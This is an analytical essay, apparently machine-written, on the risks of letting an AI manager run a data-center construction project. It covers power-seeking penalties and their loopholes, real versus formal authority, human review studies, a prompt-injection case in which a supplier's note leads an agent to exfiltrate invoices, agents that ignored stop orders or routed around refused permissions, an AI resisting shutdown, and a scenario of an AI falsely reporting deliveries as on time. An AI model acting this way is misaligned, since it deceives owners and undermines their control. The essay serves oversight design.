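This seems to be a strong objection to the counting argument, but it's less reassuring for the owner of a building site, who is worried about much smaller harms than the end of humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He mainly disputes the third. He points out that people who find money useful generally don't rob banks, but he agrees that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power.

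An AI that pursues control only moderately could still cause trouble on a project. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI supply-chain manager that keeps backup suppliers, prefers having its own computing resources and resists being shut down at busy times. All three make deliveries more reliable, but an owner might welcome the backup suppliers and object to the other two.

Thorstad also argues that newer AI systems understand instructions too well to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer quickly, it would give people tumors to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But the café agent Mona broke a promise about employees' names, which suggests that a good answer in a conversation is limited evidence of how an AI will behave on a long job.

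### A penalty on the AI's own power

An owner who can't predict what the AI wants could ask its developer for a power penalty. Attainable utility preservation, the method in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the AI a set of side goals that have nothing to do with its task. It then penalizes any action that changes how well the AI could pursue them:

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

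R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ measures how well the AI could pursue side goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the vertical bars, the penalty applies to losses of ability as well as gains.

That symmetry is a problem for construction, because building removes options. Once a data hall stands on the site, nobody can easily put housing there, so the AI loses some ability to pursue any side goal that involves housing. A penalty on all physical change would be even worse, because it would penalize the AI for every truckload of concrete, though the concrete gives it no power. If either penalty is heavy enough, the AI's best plan is to build nothing.

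It makes more sense to penalize only increases in the AI's own power:

score = value of the project − c × (the AI's power under the plan − its power if it does nothing)

Any decrease counts as zero. The toy case shows how much depends on c. Suppose that doing nothing leaves the AI with one reachable outcome and a power of 0.50. Under a restrained plan, the owner signs the large contracts, and the AI completes a project worth 1.00 and has four reachable outcomes. Under a grasping plan, the AI collects every login and has 99 reachable outcomes. The project finishes a little sooner, so it is worth 1.05.

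| Penalty strength c | Restrained plan | Grasping plan | Doing nothing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0 | Collects the logins |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0 | Builds with restraint |
| 5 | −0.50 | −1.40 | 0 | Builds nothing |

Any c between about 0.26 and 3.33 gives the result the owner wants. The range is this wide only because the example has three simple plans. On a real project nobody would know the range in advance, and it might change from month to month. If the grasping plan were worth 2.00 because it avoided a long delay, no value of c would work, because c would have to exceed about 5.3 to rule that plan out, and at that level doing nothing would beat the restrained plan.

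Another serious objection from critics is that it's hard to say what counts as a gain in power. Repairing a broken crane restores an ability the AI had last week, while hiring a second crane adds one, but a better maintenance plan could count as either. Reading the soil report also makes the AI more capable, and an owner wouldn't want to discourage that.

Another objection is that the AI could let someone else gain the power. It might set up a second program that has no penalty, or persuade a contractor's AI to hold the spare credit line. Its own score wouldn't suffer unless the formula counted everything the helper would do for it.

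The penalty also doesn't cover harm that brings the AI no power. For example, it doesn't cover omitting a fire door to save a day, though people may die as a result. The penalty applies only to increases in power. If it also applied to losses, the AI would have a reason to resist being switched off, since that takes away nearly every option it has.

The hardest objection for an owner to answer might be that a developer whose AI accepts slower plans may lose business to one whose AI doesn't. A buyer comparing quotations will see the completion dates more easily than the penalty.

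*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes methods of this kind because they assess the situation from the AI's side and don't measure what people can do. An AI with little power could still leave the owner with little, for example by advising her to sign a 20-year contract that she can't get out of.

Alternatively, the AI could be designed to increase people's power directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure based on people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, taking into account what they know about the AI's behavior. For the data center, the AI would score higher on this measure by leaving the owner able to sell the building, enlarge it or hire another manager.

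This approach depends on measuring the right thing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine an interface rewired so that every goal produces the wrong outcome. An observer can still work out from the results what the person was trying to do, so a measure based on that information stays at its maximum even though the person never succeeds. They conclude that only measures of whether people attain their goals offer any guarantee, and they don't claim that even those would be safe as an AI's sole objective. One danger is that an AI could improve its score by influencing which goals are counted. For example, an AI manager could convince the owner that she only ever wanted one kind of building, which would make it easier to give her the power to attain all her listed goals.

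A penalty, or a measure of the owner's power, seems most useful as an addition to the limits on logins and money, because an owner can check whether the AI has the bank password but can't easily check whether a number inside its training process describes her data center correctly.

### What the finished building could give the AI

During construction, most of the AI's power comes from orders, crews and site access, and that power fades when the job ends. The finished building could then provide a new kind of power, and the amount depends on what the owner has built.

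| Finished asset | What the AI could do with a login it kept | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Housing block | Redirect rent, or control doors and heating | The bank and the owner would miss the money, and tenants would complain |
| Robot factory | Change what the factory makes, or install its own software on the robots | The factory needs parts and mechanics, and the robots leave in trucks that people can count |
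| Data center | Run more AI programs, or cut power and cooling to the tenants | Operators can monitor the computers, and the utility can cut off the electricity |

A housing block would add the least to an AI's capabilities. Suppose 200 apartments each rent for $2,000 a month. The $400,000 in monthly rent would be useful to almost anyone, but it goes through a bank account, and a lender expecting payment would quickly notice if the rent stopped. An AI that controlled the doors could make the tenants miserable, but that wouldn't make it much more capable.

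A robot factory is more worrying because its robots can do some of the physical work that otherwise needs a willing crew. If they could also build and repair robots, the AI would depend less on people over time. Today it would still need suppliers for motors and chips, mechanics for the production line, and a way to get robots out of the building without anyone questioning the shipments.

The data center produces computing power, which an AI can use immediately and without moving anything through the gate. If the building draws 90 megawatts and each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the building holds 45,000 chips. An AI that kept 0.1 percent of them for itself would have 45, which might be enough to run several copies of a large model. Missing rent appears on a bank statement, but the operator might attribute 45 busy chips to faults or maintenance.

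An AI manager normally runs on its supplier's computers, and it can't copy itself into the new building unless it obtains the model's files. The supplier's security therefore matters to the owner too, though the owner has no direct control over it. Even without those files, the AI might be able to run a different, freely available model in the building.

The AI's planning horizon affects how much any of this would matter to it. In the POWER formula, a benefit that arrives after 500 days has a weight of γ⁵⁰⁰ relative to one that arrives today. If γ is 0.99 per day, the weight is less than 1 percent, so the finished building hardly counts. If γ is 0.999, the weight is about 61 percent. An owner wants a manager that plans far enough ahead to order a transformer two years early, and such a manager would probably also give weight to the finished building.

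The same arrangement can therefore be acceptable for one project and reckless for another. An owner curious about letting an AI direct a company could try it with a small housing block, where a mistake costs money and the tenants can sue. With a data center, the AI would still be directing the company when the center's computers were turned on. Giving the AI limited authority makes more sense there, and that authority should end at handover. Before the first chips arrive, people working independently of the AI should change every password it used to test the power and cooling, and a separate operator should set up the computers.

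## Whether owners keep real control

An owner that gives its AI manager limited authority still holds the land, the bank account and the right to refuse. But the owner might decide very little, because someone who can't judge a proposal has no good reason to turn it down. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives an economic model of this distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions.

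In the model, a boss and a subordinate look for the best of several projects. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for the boss. Each person either learns what all the projects are worth or learns nothing. An informed boss picks her own favorite. An uninformed boss accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since choosing for herself could leave her with the very bad project. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

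Suppose the owner knows enough about 10 percent of decisions, and the AI, independently, knows enough about 90 percent. The owner's choice then settles 10 percent, and the AI's proposal settles 81 percent, which is 90 percent of the rest. Neither knows enough about the remaining 9 percent, so nothing happens. Doing nothing on a building site can cost $5 million a month, so an uninformed owner is probably even more willing to accept a proposal than in the model.

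The 81 percent does no harm if the owner and the AI want the same things, because the AI then proposes what the owner would have chosen anyway. Aghion and Tirole measure agreement with a number α between 0 and 1. If the owner's best option is worth B, the AI's favorite is worth αB to the owner on average:

owner's expected gain = EB + (1 − E)eαB

E and e are the chances that the owner and the AI are informed. The formula leaves out what the owner spends on checking. If B is $100,000 and e is 90 percent, the owner can expect the following from each decision:

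| Agreement (α) | Owner has the final say and is informed 10% of the time | AI has the final say | Owner has the final say and is informed 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $91,000 | $91,000 | $94,000 |
| 0.5 | $50,500 | $46,000 | $67,000 |
| 0.2 | $26,200 | $19,000 | $50,800 |

At an α of 0.5, having the final say is worth only $4,500 per decision to an owner who is rarely informed, because the right to overrule the AI matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. Raising the owner's knowledge from 10 to 40 percent is worth $16,500, so an owner who keeps the right to approve every decision but hires nobody to study the proposals has kept the less valuable part of their control.

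### When the AI's interests differ

An AI whose supplier gets a bonus if the project opens early may favor the faster of two ways to deal with contaminated soil, even if the owner would prefer the slower one.

The owner gains more from checking when agreement is low. In the example above, being informed about a decision is worth $19,000 at an α of 0.9 and $82,000 at 0.2. The owner can't observe α, but it can guess which proposals deserve suspicion. Obvious ones include extending the AI supplier's contract and anything else that would make the AI harder to replace.

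A human subordinate puts in less effort if he expects his boss to check his work and overrule him, which is one of the main reasons to delegate in the model. Checking an AI is much less likely to reduce its effort, so an owner can do it as often as the owner's resources allow.

The model also predicts that a well-informed subordinate may withhold information from his boss. He gains from informing her only if the share of his best outcome that he gets from her favorite option exceeds his own chance of being informed. For an AI informed 90 percent of the time, that share would have to exceed 90 percent. An AI trained to be candid might not act on this calculation, but the owner shouldn't rely on it as the only source of information.

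Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss investigates less when a decision is urgent, and they suggest that a subordinate might therefore delay a proposal the boss would dislike. A request that arrives at 4 p.m. on the day an offer expires deserves extra attention, although a slow supplier will usually be the reason for the delay.

An uninformed owner can still benefit somewhat from a veto. If one of the options would be disastrous, such as a foundation that blocks the fire lane, the owner can refuse to sign until the AI provides evidence that its proposal isn't that one. This works only if someone can verify the evidence, and it doesn't help with options the AI never mentions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the same theory to AI, points out that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how it describes the trade-offs.

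### How well people review an AI's proposals

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who reviewed requests from an AI agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
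|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with related steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Decisions were clearly better with more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

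The volunteers came from social media and had no money at stake, so a finance director might do better. If she did no better and should refuse 1 percent of the 3,725 decisions on the data center, then with a full log she would approve about 12 of the 37 bad requests and refuse about 460 harmless ones. She would also see far fewer bad requests than the volunteers did, which would probably make her less watchful.

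Standing rules may not spare her much of this work, and they may protect her less than approving each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's tasks required. People who approved each action separately let through 40 percent of those seven, while people who had first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data let through 60 percent. Most of their rules were "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance it offered. People in every group reported a high level of control, so an owner's feeling of control is poor evidence that she has it.

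Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower.

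Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI's help caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help were, if anything, too cautious. They missed useful advice 3.9 percent of the time and gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice 1.7 percent of the time.

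One likely reason for the difference is that a court reviewer has the file and a list of requirements to check it against. A finance director deciding whether $310,000 is a fair price for rerouting a drain has neither, unless someone other than the AI supplies them.

It may also help if an engineer forms her own view first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing an AI's answers made people more accurate where the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer didn't show this pattern. So she could price the pipe and the digging before opening the AI's recommendation.

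None of these experiments lasted two years. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A junior reviewer may also hesitate to contradict a system that is usually right. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) compares this to aviation, where a large gap in experience or rank can stop people from voicing concerns.

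Most AI agents in use today also work in much shorter stretches than a construction manager would. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. An owner choosing between AI managers should ask how well each one identifies its doubtful decisions.

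### Inspectors, estimates and records

A second reviewer adds much more if he makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the finance director misses a third of inflated prices, and so does an outside cost consultant. If their mistakes are unrelated, only a ninth of inflated prices will get past both of them. But if the consultant multiplies his own rates by quantities that the AI supplied, a false quantity will mislead them both, so hiring him will have achieved little.

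| Check | What it could reveal | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspector | Missing or faulty work, or work in the wrong place | The AI chooses when and where the inspector looks |
| Separate cost estimate | An inflated price, or a cheaper option nobody mentioned | The estimator relies on the AI's quantities |
| Records outside the AI's control | Orders, payments and messages the AI left out of its reports | The AI can edit the records or decide what goes into them |

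Inspectors and estimators catch different problems. An inspector can see that a drain is only half finished when the certificate covers all of it, but he can't tell whether the owner needed a new drain. An engineer who prices the work separately might find that out.

Records are most useful when they show how several harmless-looking steps fit together. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer can see what went into the file. Similarly, three separate orders can each look harmless until the reviewer sees that together they make up one transformer.

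Hossain and colleagues' system records what the agent actually does, not what the agent says it did. An owner can do something similar with ordinary office systems. The bank sends statements to the finance department, the gatekeeper logs each delivery, and the mail server copies every message to an archive the AI can read but not change. Someone still has to compare these records with the AI's reports. Even when the screen linked the relevant steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

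### Limits that hold when the AI ignores them

An owner can't rely only on limits written into the AI's instructions, as reports from 2026 show. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused an agent's permission requests several times, and the agent continued by another method.

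These reports concern office and software work, but the same cause could easily arise on a building project. A written limit is one of thousands of pieces of text the AI has to weigh, and a supplier's email may contradict it. But if the bank rejects every payment above $2 million, the limit holds no matter why the AI tries to exceed it.

In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions. For one agent, the share of attempts that ended in a forbidden effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. The monitor detected 89.2 percent of violations overall. Yan tested a filter that used a language model to sort software tools by their consequences. The filter would have let through 14 percent of the tools that a user had banned.

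The most dependable limits are those that ordinary software can enforce without interpreting anything, such as a maximum payment, a list of approved bank accounts or a boundary around the area where a machine may dig. A rule against misleading contractors is just as important, but such software can't enforce it, so the owner has to rely on people.

Users can also switch off a safeguard themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files. Human review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically. An owner could require two people's consent before anyone switches off a safeguard, since the temptation to do so will be strongest when the project is late.

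### Dividing the project into bounded tasks

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks a large project doesn't need a single AI in charge. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he takes human institutions as his model. Planning teams produce alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, and separate units carry out tasks with fixed scopes and budgets. Others monitor the results and revise the plan. People sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, although no one person understood or controlled everything.

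Drexler would give AI systems most of these roles and leave the choice among plans to people, with other AIs advising them. He argues in *The Platform* that writing even a very ambitious plan is a limited task. A system can write a 20-year plan without having the goal of carrying it out, and people will discard most of the plans they receive. He accepts that the argument from instrumental convergence applies to a system with an unbounded, persistent goal, but not to one that only has to finish a single task on time and within budget.

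Construction suits this approach well because builders already divide projects into packages. For the data center, three AIs from different suppliers could each propose a construction sequence, and a fourth could look for faults in all three. The director then picks a sequence. Separate systems carry out the tasks, each with its own budget and end date, and the AI that compares bids never gets access to the machines.

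Competing plans should also leave the director better informed, since each planner has a reason to point out what the others left out. This helps less if all three planners run on the same model.

To reduce the risk that the AIs collude, Drexler proposes giving them opposing roles, different training and limited contact. But a construction project needs a lot of contact between them. If the transformer is three weeks late, the schedule, the crane booking and the cable crew all have to change. If one AI makes those changes, it becomes the AI manager again, with much the same real authority. If people make them, the owner has to pay for their work and for the time spent waiting.

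A fixed budget doesn't prevent every kind of harm either. Drexler writes that optimizing a bounded task means using fewer resources, but an AI that minimizes concrete could make a slab too thin. Each task also needs a quality standard and someone to check that the work meets it.

Drexler makes a good case that owners could build this way, but he doesn't show that they will, especially if a rival with a single AI in charge finishes sooner.

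### Competition and liability

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI seizes it or disobeys anyone. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. As AI gets better at that work, firms come under pressure to hand it decisions as well as tasks. A company that insists on strict human oversight is slower and may lose its business to one that doesn't.

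Suppose one developer reviews every decision on its data center and opens 47 working days late, at a cost of about $11 million. A rival reviews nothing and runs a 3 percent risk, an invented figure, of a disaster that would cost it $200 million. The rival's expected loss is $6 million, so it does better on average. In 97 cases out of 100, the rival will also appear to have done nothing wrong, and its customers and lenders may conclude that review is a waste of money.

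The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower and less one-sided change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organizations and laws limit how quickly AI spreads, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think poorly controlled AI will make too many costly errors to be good business, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive to keep people in charge. In the example, if the rival also had to pay for $300 million of harm to its neighbors and tenants, its expected loss would rise to $15 million, and the careful developer would do better.

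Construction already has many institutions of this kind, including building departments, licensed engineers, lenders and insurers. They will probably slow the transfer of formal authority to AI. But most, like the county's plan checkers, are much less likely to notice a transfer of real authority. Liability is better in this respect because it depends on what happened to the building. However, it works only if the defendant can pay, and a project company often can't. Insurers could help by asking for evidence of actual review, such as a list of the proposals the owner rejected and the reasons.

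Kulveit and colleagues' larger argument, about humanity as a whole, depends on more than competition between developers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like theirs and points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales adds that the claim that AI will gain power is separate from the claim that people will lose it, and each needs its own argument.

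One of Kulveit and colleagues' mechanisms applies to a single owner, though. They expect firms to stop investing in human skills once the firms think AI will take over the work. An owner that hasn't trained a project manager in ten years may have the legal right to dismiss its AI but nobody to replace it.

### Removing the AI from a half-built project

Suppose that on day 300 of the 500-day project, the owner's consultant finds that the AI has been reporting late deliveries as on time. The owner decides to replace the AI.

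The first job is to make the site safe, which means some work has to continue. Pumps have to keep the trench dry, and a crew halfway through a concrete pour usually has to finish it. The foreman and the safety manager decide which tasks to finish. They stop each driverless machine using the procedure engineers have set for it.

Meanwhile, someone outside the AI's control closes its accounts for email, purchasing, the contract communication system, payment requests and the machine queue. This should take minutes, because an AI without email can still place orders through the purchasing system. Accounts that the AI opened itself are the hardest to find. It may have a login on a supplier's website, an automatic reorder for gravel, or a second program running on a rented computer. The owner should close these accounts without deleting their contents, because the successor will need them and a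 court might too.

When a person takes over from the AI, the owner has to tell the contractors and suppliers the same day. Until they know, the AI's messages may still bind the owner. An offer the AI has already sent can become a contract if the supplier accepts it, so the owner should use the same notice to withdraw every open offer. The owner should also name the person who now gives instructions and specify which of the AI's recent instructions still stand.

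If the construction contract names a person as Project Manager and the AI only works for her, she can carry on without it. Replacing her is a more formal process. NEC4 lets the owner replace the Project Manager after notifying the contractor of the new name, but FIDIC's 2017 contracts require at least 42 days' notice before a new Engineer takes over.

If the project company signed the contracts, it keeps them when the AI is replaced. If the AI's supplier signed them, as a manager at risk would, each contractor normally has to consent to the transfer and may ask for something in return. The successor also needs the current drawings, the schedule, the open claims, and the reasons behind past decisions. The owner can test these records by picking 20 old questions from contractors and seeing whether a newcomer can use the records to explain the answers.

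The successor could be a human team, another AI or both. Another company's AI may run on the same underlying model and have the same faults. Whoever takes over will hesitate to accept responsibility for work already covered by concrete, so the owner may have to pay for new tests or for opening up a few finished sections. The old AI could stay available for a few weeks to answer questions, without permission to send or change anything. Since the owner is dismissing it for false reports, someone should check its answers against the records.

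Most of the expense comes from delay. The following figures are invented:

| Cost | Nothing agreed beforehand | Terms agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed opening | $6.9 million (six weeks) | $1.15 million (one week) |
| Contractors' claims for waiting | $1.5 million | $250,000 |
| Reconstructing records | $600,000 | $50,000 |
| Testing finished work again | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| Consent to transfer contracts | $400,000 | $0 |
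| Keeping a successor on standby for two years | $0 | $480,000 |
| Total | $10.2 million | $2.23 million |

Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case, in which a subordinate may start a project without approval and the boss can stop it later at a cost. The boss steps in only when letting the project continue would lose more than stopping it would cost. An owner would therefore keep an AI that was likely to lose it $9 million if removing the AI cost $10.2 million, but would dismiss it if removal cost $2.23 million. The AI's supplier can do the same calculation, and could raise its fee on day 300 knowing that the owner has no cheap alternative.

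An AI can become this expensive to remove without trying to. It only has to keep its notes in a format that nobody else can read and handle every supplier so smoothly that the staff never learn their names. The owner has the most bargaining power before it signs the AI supplier's contract, so these terms should go in at the start:

- The owner can end the AI's authority at any time without giving a reason, for a fee that doesn't grow as the project advances.
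- The project company signs the construction and supply contracts and owns every account the AI uses, including any that the AI opens.
- The AI's records go each day to storage that it can't alter, in a format that other software can open.
- The AI's supplier keeps a read-only version running for 60 days after removal and helps with the handover at a price agreed now.
- The contractors agree to follow a named deputy as soon as the owner notifies them, and the deputy has whatever qualifications the construction contract requires.
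- The deputy's team runs the site without the AI for one day every three months.

The last term costs the most because work will go more slowly on those days. But the owner would learn which passwords no longer work and which suppliers have only ever dealt with the AI, while there is still time to fix both problems.
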